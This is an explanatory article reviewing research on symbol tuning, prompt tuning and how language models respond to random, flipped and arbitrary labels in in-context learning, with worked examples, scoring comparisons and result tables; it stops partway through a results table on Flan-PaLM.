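# Symbol tuning and prompt tuning, and how they change a language model's use of labels

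## Labels in a prompt and two ways to adapt a model

Symbol tuning and prompt tuning are two methods of adapting a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, and *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced symbol tuning. Both papers came from Google, but the methods have little in common despite their similar names. Symbol tuning retrains a model on worked examples whose answers have arbitrary names such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model has to work out the task from the examples. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a few vectors (lists of numbers) to place in front of the input for one particular task.

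Both methods affect how a model uses labels, the words such as "positive" and "negative" that name the possible answers in a classification task. Some labels are mistakes, as when an annotator marks a favorable review "negative", but people sometimes redefine labels on purpose. Ideally a model would ignore the mistakes and follow the redefinitions, but a method that makes it better at one can make it worse at the other.

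### One prompt, four sets of labels

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example is a demonstration: an input together with its label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, describes prompts with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the model's prediction for a new input x, after k demonstrations, as

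argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

which is to say that the model picks, from the set C of allowed labels, the one it finds most probable given everything in the prompt. An experimenter can leave the inputs alone and change only the labels y₁ to yₖ. Here is a small film-review prompt with four versions of its labels. The last row gives the answer that an experimenter would look for in each.

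| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | foo | negative |
| "Two hours wasted." | negative | negative | bar | positive |
| "The cast is superb." | positive | positive | foo | negative |
| "Dull from start to finish." | negative | positive | bar | positive |
| New: "I laughed all the way through." | positive | positive | foo | negative |

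A model can use two signals to predict a label. One is the semantic prior, which is what the model already associates with a label word before it sees any demonstrations. For example, "positive" goes with praise in most text. The other is the input–label mapping, which is the rule linking inputs to labels in the demonstrations.

With correct labels, either signal is enough, so a good score on an ordinary prompt is weak evidence of which one the model used. Random labels are assigned by chance and contain no rule, so only the semantic prior can produce the right answer. An unrelated label such as "foo" doesn't suggest praise, so the model has to find the mapping in the demonstrations. With flipped labels, the two signals disagree. The prior favours "positive" for the new review and the mapping favours "negative", so the answer shows which signal had more weight.

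Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turn this into a formal distinction. They call it task recognition when a model works out what kind of task it has in front of it and then applies its prior, and task learning when it picks up a new mapping. Under pure task recognition the pairing of inputs with labels makes no difference:

P(y | x, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

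On the right-hand side, the model has the inputs and the labels, but not which label went with which input. In the table, the correct, random and flipped columns all contain the same four reviews, two "positive" labels and two "negative" ones. A model that only recognised the task would therefore give the same answer to all three prompts.

Setting up these conditions cleanly takes some care. Pan and colleagues found that even a symbol like "0" is biased towards "negative", so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt. They also removed wording that would reveal the task. The choice between ordinary words matters too. Replacing the label "positive" with "great" can change accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to earlier work reviewed in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025).

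### From scattered errors to a new rule

In a task with two labels, random and flipped labels lie on one scale. Suppose the two classes are equally common and an experimenter flips each demonstration's label with probability r. At r = 0.1, about one label in ten is wrong. This is label noise, a share of wrong labels among mostly correct ones, like the mistakes of a careless annotator. At r = 0.5, the labels are no more accurate than coin tosses. At r = 1, every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive", so the labels are as consistent as they were at r = 0. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this sort in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, raising the flipped share in steps. Wei was also the first author of the later paper on symbol tuning.

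Information theory gives the amount that one label reveals about the true class, in bits (one bit settles one yes-or-no question):

I(r) = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

That comes to 1 bit at r = 0, about 0.53 at r = 0.1, 0 at r = 0.5, about 0.53 again at r = 0.9, and 1 bit at r = 1. A prompt with 90% of its labels flipped is as informative as one with 10% flipped, but it indicates the opposite rule. In a short prompt, random labels can all be flipped by chance. With four demonstrations this happens one time in 16, and a model could hardly tell it from deliberate flipping. With 16 demonstrations, the number Min and colleagues use by default, the chance falls to 1 in 65,536.

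Tasks with more than two labels fit the scale less well, because a label can be wrong in several ways and a prompt full of wrong labels need not follow any rule. To get a consistent rule, the experimenter has to permute the labels. In natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna Kumar changes "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment". Wei and colleagues left such tasks out of their flipped-label experiment on symbol tuning.

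Enough demonstrations can show that the labels follow a reversed rule, but not whether the reversal was intended. An annotator might misread the coding sheet and swap "positive" and "negative" throughout. A researcher looking for complaints might deliberately mark a review "positive" when it contains one, as a medical test is positive when it finds a disease. The two prompts could be identical, but the model should ignore the reversal in the first case, because the annotator's employer wants the true sentiment, and follow it in the second.

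"Robust to misleading labels" can therefore mean either ignoring mistaken labels or following labels that somebody has redefined. When every label in a prompt is flipped, no answer satisfies both meanings. Choosing between them requires information besides the labels, such as a sentence in the prompt explaining what the labels mean, or knowledge of where the data came from.

A model that follows the majority rule in its demonstrations will tolerate one wrong label in ten, and so will a model that relies on its semantic prior and mostly ignores the demonstrations. The two behave differently only when most of the labels are flipped. A test with a few wrong labels is therefore a poor way to tell them apart, and a good result on it is no evidence that the model could follow a redefinition of the labels.

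Researchers have interpreted similar experiments in opposite ways. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) treat consistently permuted labels as false demonstrations and consider it harmful for a model to follow them. They are motivated by the case of a programmer who gives a coding model insecure code and gets more insecure code back, because the model has picked up the programmer's errors along with the program's purpose. *Larger Language Models* treats following flipped labels as an ability, since the model has set aside what it already associated with the words. Wei and colleagues count this ability among the benefits of symbol tuning. The disagreement is about who wrote the labels and why, which an experiment with artificially flipped data can't settle.

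### Two ways to mark the answers

This difference also affects scoring, which can easily mislead a reader who compares figures across papers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes one common method, in which experimenters still expect the original correct answer when labels are random but expect the new relationship when labels are flipped. Some researchers score flipped-label tests differently.

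Suppose a model ordinarily labels 80 of 100 film reviews correctly. If all the labels in its demonstrations are flipped and it follows them perfectly, it reverses every answer. Only the 20 reviews it would have mislabeled now match their original labels, so it scores 20% against those labels. If the experimenter also flips the test labels, it scores 80%.

| What the model does with flipped demonstrations | Test answers keep original labels | Test answers flipped too |
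|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flip | 80% | 20% |
| Follows the flip perfectly | 20% | 80% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

In the main experiment of *Larger Language Models*, the test answers keep their original labels, so a score below 50% counts as evidence that a model has overridden its prior, and a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0%. In the symbol-tuning experiments, Wei and colleagues flip the test answers too, so the same model would score 100%. Wei and Zhou (2023) repeat this description in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, a plain-language account for Google's research blog. A score of 30% therefore means that the model mostly followed the flipped labels in the first set of results and mostly failed to in the second. The appendix of *Larger Language Models* also uses flipped test answers for one comparison.

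The scores against the original and flipped labels add up to 100% if there are two labels and the model always answers with one of them. But *Larger Language Models* reports in a footnote that small models sometimes try to answer a question when the task is to judge whether two questions are duplicates. Krishna Kumar drops unrecognisable answers, so his scores for two-label tasks do add up to 100%. After eight flipped demonstrations from SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the original labels 47.4% of the time and the flipped ones 52.6%. With correct demonstrations, it had matched the original labels 92.5% of the time. If it had classified the sentences equally well and reversed every answer, it would have matched the flipped labels 92.5% of the time, so it had largely stopped giving its usual answers without adopting the new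 rule. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, it scored 58.9% against the original labels and 27.0% against the permuted ones, so about 14% of its answers matched neither.

Krishna Kumar's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. In a two-label task those labels are always different words, so the rate is zero for every model, including one that follows the flip perfectly. The zero is therefore not proof, as he takes it to be, that models of this size cannot redefine labels. The 52.6% is the more informative figure. For tasks with several labels, Halawi and colleagues use a more useful check, measuring how often the model picks the specific label that the permutation assigns. This distinguishes a model that has copied the false rule from one that is merely confused.

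### Retraining the model or adding to its input

Symbol tuning and prompt tuning are each compared with an older method. Prompt tuning is compared with full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights on one task. Lester and colleagues call this "model tuning" and object mainly to the storage it requires, because every task needs its own copy of the model. For the largest version of T5, the Google model they worked with, each copy has 11 billion weights.

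Symbol tuning can be compared with instruction tuning, which also trains the weights, but on many tasks phrased as instructions and with ordinary label words. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They trained a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets and wrote ten templates for each, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They tested the model on types of task they had left out of training, because they wanted it to follow instructions in general.

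An instruction like that reveals the task, and so do the labels "positive" and "negative". In the symbol-tuning paper, Wei and colleagues argue that if a model can infer the task from the instruction or the labels, nothing in its training forces it to use the demonstrations. Symbol tuning therefore removes the instruction, replaces the label words with arbitrary symbols, as in the "unrelated" column of the film-review table, and trains the weights on many tasks in that form. After this one-time training, the model should make more use of the demonstrations in any prompt, even for tasks it never trained on. That has to be tested by experiment, but the design already suggests a risk that a model attending more closely to the mapping from inputs to labels may more readily follow labels that are consistently wrong, as well as labels that have been redefined.

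Prompt tuning changes none of the model's weights. It uses labelled data from a single task to train a soft prompt, a short sequence of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. A five-vector soft prompt for the largest T5 model has 20,480 trainable numbers, compared with 11 billion in a full copy of the model. The same frozen model can serve any number of tasks, but each task needs its own soft prompt, trained separately.

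The two methods also raise questions about labels at different stages. With symbol tuning, the labels of concern are in the demonstrations a user puts in the prompt, and the question is how the model handles any that are wrong or redefined. With prompt tuning, they are in the dataset used to train the soft prompt. The trained soft prompt needs no demonstrations, so a user has none to mislabel, but any effect of bad training labels remains in its vectors.

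## Tests with random, unrelated and flipped labels

Symbol tuning and prompt tuning start from a pretrained model, which already relies on both its semantic prior and the demonstrations in its prompt. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much models rely on each by changing the labels in ordinary prompts. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in model size, number of demonstrations and scoring. Min and colleagues found that models did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. A year later, *Larger Language Models* reported that some models reverse most of their answers when the labels are flipped. Two studies from late 2025 disagree about whether small models can do this at all.

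### Random labels in 2022

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to 175 billion (GPT-3). They ran each model in two ways, which they count as twelve models. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable. On 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models), they compared prompts with no demonstrations, with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and with 16 randomly labelled demonstrations.

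Demonstrations with correct labels usually gave better results than no demonstrations. Randomising the labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels kept most of their benefit. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, retained 97% of its improvement in multiple choice when every label was wrong, although its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%. In a task with two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping the labels, so these models were largely ignoring a consistent rule.

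The demonstrations were useful for other reasons. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered the direct method's performance by 5 to 16 points. Because they paired these words with the inputs at random, the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn unrelated labels that follow a rule, but it did show that models benefit from seeing which answers are possible. On this reading, the demonstrations indicate what kind of text and answer to expect, and the model classifies the inputs using its semantic prior.

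MetaICL, a version of the older model GPT-2 Large with further training on many tasks presented through demonstrations, had the smallest loss, 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues concluded that this training had encouraged the model to ignore the input–label mapping. Symbol tuning also trains on demonstrations but aims for the opposite effect, so adding demonstrations to the training data is evidently not enough to make a model use the mapping.

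The 2022 result has a weakness, which Min and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. With the direct method, several models did no better than chance on many of the datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their performance much.

### Flipped and unrelated labels in 2023

*Larger Language Models*, from March 2023, tested five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. It used seven tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and textual entailment, and 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a two-label task. The flipped-label experiment left out one task, a question-classification set with six classes.

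Text-davinci-002, the strongest of the InstructGPT models, averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct demonstrations and 22.5% with every label flipped. The test answers kept their original labels, so a low score means the model followed the flipped labels. A model that reversed all its usual answers would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 reversed most of them. PaLM fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. They had stopped giving their usual answers but hadn't adopted the new rule. Smaller models in the other families barely changed their answers. This agrees with Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3.

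Unrelated labels produced a similar pattern. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary labels, small models lost far more accuracy than large ones, and additional demonstrations helped the large models more. The results depended heavily on the task. On textual entailment, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion weights stayed near chance, and only the version with 540 billion did clearly better. On film-review sentiment, even small models beat chance without many demonstrations. The paper calls the ability to learn such mappings "emergent", meaning that it appears only above a certain size, but this was not true for several of its tasks.

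The paper's most important result for symbol tuning is that instruction tuning made models better at picking up a new mapping when the label words carried no meaning, but worse at it when they did. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion version. With flipped labels, however, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, even when every demonstration contradicted the prior. Symbol tuning was partly a response to this loss of ability to follow flipped labels, and its effect on that ability was one of the main things its inventors measured.

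It is less clear that every kind of instruction tuning makes models worse at following flipped labels. InstructGPT models were also trained to follow instructions, and one of them followed flipped labels better than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues chose not to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two families differed in other ways. The evidence that instruction tuning has this effect therefore comes from one pair of model families, with 100 test examples per task.

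All these models are now several generations old, so the size thresholds in the 2022 and 2023 papers, such as GPT-3's failure to follow flipped labels at 175 billion weights, are a poor guide to what a model of the same size would do today.

### A prior that more demonstrations did not remove

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed parts of both papers. They tested the open models LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, and measured performance at every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as fit in the prompt. They also recorded the probability a model gave to each label. Accuracy alone doesn't show a drop in a model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 60%, because its answer stays the same.

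By this measure random labels did matter. When the demonstrations had them, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights gave the correct labels less probability on all nine tasks. On film reviews the average log likelihood of the correct label fell by 0.51, which is a drop of about 40% in its typical probability if the logarithms are natural.

Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why Min and colleagues missed this effect in their 2022 experiments. Min and colleagues looked only at final answers and stopped at 16 demonstrations, but the effect grows with more demonstrations. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and the effect is stronger in larger models. On some tasks their models may also have been close to guessing. The 2022 finding that accuracy held up still stands for those models and that length of prompt, but the work by Kossen and colleagues counts against the broader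 conclusion that models learn nothing from the pairing of inputs and labels.

The clearest evidence for learning came from a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the paper's authors collected private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to decide who had written each one. A prior about sentiment or topic doesn't help, because only the demonstrations contain information about the two writers' styles. Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon with 7 billion weights did better than chance.

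With flipped labels, the models also rose above chance when scored against the flipped rule. But they remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations stopped narrowing the gap well before the prompt was full. The models learned neutral labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. Stating in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference once there were more. Kossen and colleagues conclude that what a model learned about labels in pretraining has a permanent effect that demonstrations cannot overcome.

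The curves end at the input limit of a 2023 model, so "permanent" is a strong word for what they show. The disagreement with *Larger Language Models* is also partly about whether overriding a prior means giving the flipped label most of the time or becoming as sure of the flipped rule as of the ordinary one. Some models in both papers met the first standard, but none that Kossen and colleagues tested met the second. Kossen and colleagues object more directly to the claim that small models leave their answers unchanged, since even models with 7 billion weights shifted towards the flipped labels in their tests.

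The researchers also changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt. One version put the demonstrations with ordinary labels first, then those with flipped labels. Another reversed the order, and a third alternated the two. All three had equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, yet the predictions differed, and models tended to follow the rule that appeared last. A few mislabelled demonstrations could therefore do more harm at the end of a prompt than at the beginning.

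### Small models since 2025

In November 2025, Krishna Kumar tested flipped labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. He asks whether prompts can override what labels mean to such models, and answers "decisively no". His main evidence is a semantic override rate of zero, but every model had to score zero, because the rate counts only answers that match both a label and its flipped counterpart. No answer can do that in either his two-label tasks or his three-label inference tasks.

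The abstract defines the rate differently, as "correctness under flipped semantics". The paper reports that quantity under the name "prompt alignment", and it is far from zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the flipped rule 52.6% of the time on SST-2 after eight flipped demonstrations, 51.6% on a second set of film reviews and 55.3% on a paraphrase test, but only 28.4% on a set of duplicate questions.

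Krishna Kumar's prompts also made it harder than necessary for models to follow the flipped labels. Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, followed by demonstrations with the labels reversed. A model that kept to the labels' ordinary meanings was therefore still following the instruction. He used at most eight demonstrations, and the effect was still growing at that point. On the sentiment tasks, accuracy against the original labels fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 after eight.

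A longer test in *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) suggests where that trend might lead. The study used language models to detect advertisements for drugs, gambling and other illegal trade. It gave Mistral-7B-Instruct demonstrations labelled "benign" and "illicit", the same demonstrations with those labels swapped, or demonstrations with abstract labels such as "A" and "B". Krishna Kumar's eight models include a slightly later version of this model.

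The model did poorly with the exchanged labels when it saw fewer than 16 demonstrations. With 32 or more, it did as well as with the original labels, or slightly better. This pattern makes sense only if Wu and colleagues scored answers against the exchanged labels, because a model learning the exchange would otherwise have got worse with more demonstrations. An instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters can therefore learn a flipped rule in at least one two-label task.

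The result didn't extend to unrelated labels in a harder task, which was sorting texts into 13 categories. The model did much worse with abstract labels than with meaningful ones at every number of demonstrations. A word like "gambling" helps the model recognize which texts belong in a category, but if the label is an arbitrary letter, the model has to work out the category from a few examples.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, from October 2025, seems to contradict Krishna Kumar outright. It reports that all seven models tested learned flipped tasks, though they had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Three were transformers, the usual design, which use a mechanism called attention to refer back to any earlier word in the prompt. Two were state-space models, which process text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size, and two were hybrids of these designs. The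 researchers used up to 32 demonstrations and flipped the test answers as well as the demonstration labels.

They measured learning as the gain over the corresponding prompt without demonstrations. This makes a positive result easy to get. A model that normally classifies 90% of reviews correctly agrees with the flipped labels on only 10% before it sees any demonstrations. If flipped demonstrations merely reduce it to guessing, its agreement rises to 50%, a gain of 40 points.

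Krishna Kumar's own data can be scored this way. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so it agreed with the flipped labels on about 9.6%. Eight flipped demonstrations raised this agreement to 52.6%, a gain of 43 points. The same answers count as learning the flipped task by one paper's standard and as complete failure by the other's. Neither standard compares the 52.6% with the 92.5% that a full reversal would have produced.

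*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* also repeated the experiment with different shares of correct labels, and its results contradicted those of Min and colleagues. In tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, every model's performance depended on how many labels were correct. When three quarters were correct, most models still improved with more demonstrations, but when only a quarter were correct, more demonstrations made them worse. These newer models are smaller than most of those from 2022 yet seem to respond to labels more, so sensitivity to labels can't depend on size alone. The paper doesn't test what causes the difference.

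### Identical labels and nonsense labels

The prompts in all these experiments showed the model the labels it was supposed to use, usually in roughly equal numbers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested what happens when every demonstration has the same label. A typical item was a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", which the model had to complete with "dog" or "cat". Liu tested six models with up to 8 billion weights, giving each one eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", followed by the description of a dog.

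With only one label in the prompt, accuracy was 12% or less in every model and zero in four of them. With balanced labels, the models reached 51 to 86%, although the weaker ones varied widely from prompt to prompt. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six, still reached 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but fell to zero with no "dog" labels. In another test, a single correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last and made no difference if it came first. Software that picks the demonstrations most similar to a new input could easily produce a prompt with only one label, so this failure could occur in practice even when every demonstration is labelled correctly.

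Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", and assigned them to the eight demonstrations at random. Unlike the unrelated labels in *Larger Language Models*, these follow no rule. The models gave the five words a combined probability of 42 to 67% as the next answer, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu infers that a model treats the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers, whatever they mean.

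The first figure is good evidence that models adopt a list of answers from the prompt, which fits the 2022 experiments, where the label set was important. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The nonsense words did not raise the probability of "dog", but there is little sign that they lowered it. In a version of the task with four animals and no demonstrations, three of the models also gave the correct animal a probability of 0.2% or less, yet still ranked it above the other animals most of the time. A language model that has seen no labels spreads its probability over thousands of possible continuations.

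Another of Liu's tests suggests that models don't always treat the demonstrated labels as the complete set of answers. Liu removed "dog" from the four animal labels in the demonstrations and kept "cat", "bird" and "fish". Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" 35% of the probability and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%, though both gave it less than when it was among the labels. These models inferred a category of answers and filled in the missing member from their prior. Only Pythia-1B, which gave "dog" 3.5%, behaved as though the demonstrated labels were the only possible answers.

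Liu presents the nonsense-label result as evidence against a well-known theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. In this theory, a model infers the hidden concept that produced the text in its prompt and uses it to predict the next word. Liu argues that a jumble of nonsense words corresponds to no concept, so if the theory were right, the model would not settle on a concept and would give sensible answers such as "dog".

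This follows only if the learner considers nothing but meaningful classifications. A Bayesian learner could also consider the hypothesis that the answers are drawn at random from a short list of words. Eight demonstrations that use five words, three of them twice, are strong evidence for that hypothesis, because the same odd words would be unlikely to recur under almost any other. A learner who accepted it would expect another word from the list and assign almost no probability to "dog".

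The size of the effect is also within reach of a Bayesian model. One standard model of a list of unknown length, the Chinese restaurant process, gives the probability that the next item repeats an earlier one as

n / (n + θ),

where n is the number of items so far and θ expresses how readily the learner expects new ones. After eight labels, θ = 4 gives 67% and θ = 11 gives 42%, the two ends of Liu's range. When all eight labels were the same nonsense word, the models gave it more than 92%, and a learner that also estimated θ from the prompt would likewise expect fewer new words in that case. Picking θ to fit the data doesn't show that the models work this way. It does show that the data fail to rule out a Bayesian account, except for a narrow version whose hypotheses are all meaningful concepts.

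Liu's second argument is based on what happens inside the models. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would answer if it stopped at an intermediate one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated answers were almost always correct at layers 9 to 11, even with eight misleading labels, but none were correct by layer 14. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would reach the correct answer and then discard it.

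But the Bayesian theory is about which answers follow from which prompts, not the order in which a network computes them. A network could compute the ordinary answer first and then give it little weight because of the labels. Liu also says that the experiments do not contest descriptions at the theory's level. Accuracy also dropped over the later layers when the labels were balanced, from nearly 100% to 49%, so those layers were not responding only to misleading labels.

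### Attention heads for arbitrary and meaningful labels

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) trace how a model gets from the demonstrations to a label. They studied three transformers with 3 to 4 billion weights, using prompts of up to twelve short sentences with two labels. Their explanation mostly involves attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. To find out what a head does, they replaced its output with an average, or with its output on a nearly identical prompt, and checked how much the answer changed.

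With arbitrary labels, Qwen3-4B works roughly as follows. About twenty heads in the middle layers, the "writers", copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label after it. The position of a "foo" then holds both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint". Two other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "readers" in the upper layers compare that class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. About two dozen "brakes" counteract the readers' bias toward the most recent label.

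The reader heads also depend on repeated labels. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and if none has, the reader heads mostly attend to the first word of the prompt and retrieve nothing. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A Bayesian learner would also use repetition to infer that the answers come from a list, so this mechanism is compatible with the Bayesian theory.

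The model did not learn some rules at all. For instance, when labels depended on the third letter of a word, it learned nothing from any number of demonstrations, because its internal state at that point did not represent the relevant feature. A model can more easily attach a new name to a class it already distinguishes than learn a new class.

To test labels with meanings of their own, Gao and Gao gave the models sentences about animals and food with the labels "animal" and "food", and then with the two words exchanged. They scored each prompt by its margin, the log probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels the demonstrations and the semantic prior pull the same way, and with flipped labels they pull in opposite directions:

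ordinary margin = R + P
flipped margin = R − P.

R is the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations, and P is the part that depends on the meaning of the words. Both come from adding and subtracting the two measured margins.

The heads that were enough for arbitrary labels preserved only a quarter to a half of R here in the three models. Gao and Gao searched for the rest and found 110 more heads in Qwen3-4B, for a total of 189. The strongest additions are readers, which attend to the labels that match the answer, and others are brakes or help turn what the readers have collected into an output. When the labels are arbitrary, these heads attend to the same places but have almost no effect on the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can pass on a familiar word like "animal" than an arbitrary token. The other two models needed fewer additions, 52 in Llama-3.2-3B and 15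 in SmolLM3-3B.

None of these heads supplies the prior, P, which comes mainly from other parts of the network, including the feed-forward layers that process each position separately. A model that reads labels from its demonstrations therefore has to give the demonstrations more weight than what the label words already mean. Gao and Gao measured how well four sizes of Qwen3 do this.

| Weights | Ordinary margin | Flipped margin | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) |
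|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

As models in this family get larger, the prior grows to about two and a half times its original strength, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster, so larger models follow flipped labels better. This helps to reconcile *Larger Language Models*, where the demonstrations outweigh the prior in large models, with Kossen and colleagues' finding that the prior never goes away. Even in the 8-billion model, the demonstrations outweigh the prior only modestly. Its flipped margin of 1.05 means that it favoured the demonstrated label by a factor of just under three, compared with more than 800 for ordinary labels.

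Gao and Gao attribute part of the improvement to heads that suppress word meaning, whose combined effect rises along with the flipped margin. The combined effect of the reader heads also rises at every model size, so four models are too few to tell which group of heads matters more.

In an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, R rose to 7.30 and P to 6.75. The flipped margin was therefore 0.55, slightly higher than the original model's 0.35. Instruction tuning had clearly made Flan-PaLM rely more on its prior, but in this model it increased R and P by about the same factor, so the balance between them stayed almost the same.

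## Symbol tuning on Flan-PaLM

Instruction tuning had left Flan-PaLM unable to follow flipped labels, and Wei and colleagues tested whether a short second round of training could restore this ability. They trained Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and a fourth model from the same family that also had 62 billion weights but was pretrained on 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 780 billion.

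### From a dataset item to a training prompt

Wei and colleagues drew the training data from 22 public datasets on inference, sentiment, paraphrase, topic, common-sense questions and a few other subjects, such as irony and offensive language. They used only classification datasets because the method needs a fixed set of labels to replace. They took at most 25,000 items from each dataset, for a total of 291,693, because the datasets ranged in size from 250 items to more than 500,000.

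For example, SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, labels the phrase "not-so-funny" as "negative". To build a prompt from this example, the researchers give no instruction and add between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class from the same dataset. They pick one of ten layouts at random, which may mark the two parts of each demonstration as "Input" and "Label", "X" and "Y", or "Student" and "Teacher". Then they replace each label with a symbol drawn from a set of about 30,000, of which a third are integers, a third are combinations of letters and a third are English words.

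An appendix to the paper shows the prompt this process produced for "not-so-funny". It has four demonstrations per class, and the randomly drawn labels "1132" and "peter" replace "positive" and "negative", respectively. Here are four of the eight demonstrations, followed by the item.

| Text | Label in SST-2 | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "four-star movie" | positive | 1132 |
| "can't act" | negative | peter |
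| "terrifically entertaining specimen" | positive | 1132 |
| "dumb" | negative | peter |
| "not-so-funny" | negative | the model has to answer "peter" |

The prompt leaves out the middle column. To answer "peter", the model has to infer what the texts labelled "peter" have in common and that "not-so-funny" shares it. It can't memorise the answer, because the next prompt uses different symbols.

Symbol tuning took 4,000 steps for the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models and 1,000 for the 540-billion-parameter model, compared with 21,000 to 60,000 steps for their original instruction tuning. It took about six hours on 512 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the largest model and about an hour on 64 chips for the smallest.

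Most of the change in performance came in the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The 540-billion-parameter model then got worse in every setting. Wei and colleagues think this may mean that large models need more varied training data. They saw the decline on the same tasks they used for their main results, and those results use its 1,000-step version, so the figures for the largest model may be slightly too high.

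### Eleven unseen tasks

The researchers used eleven datasets for testing, none of which appear in the symbol-tuning data or among the roughly 1,800 tasks in Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning. Six have two classes and require the model to identify subjective sentences, hate speech, complaints on Twitter, unfair terms of service, adverse drug reactions, or sentences from court rulings that overrule an earlier decision. The other five have three classes. In four of these, the model classifies a tweet's stance on a topic (abortion, atheism, feminism or Hillary Clinton), and in the fifth it sorts institutions into universities, companies and research institutes. Random guessing would average 42.4%.

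Each prompt had four demonstrations per class. The researchers ran every task with and without an instruction, and with either relevant labels or symbols from a set of about 270,000 that the models had not seen in training. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning.

| Model (weights) | Relevant labels and instruction | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
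| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
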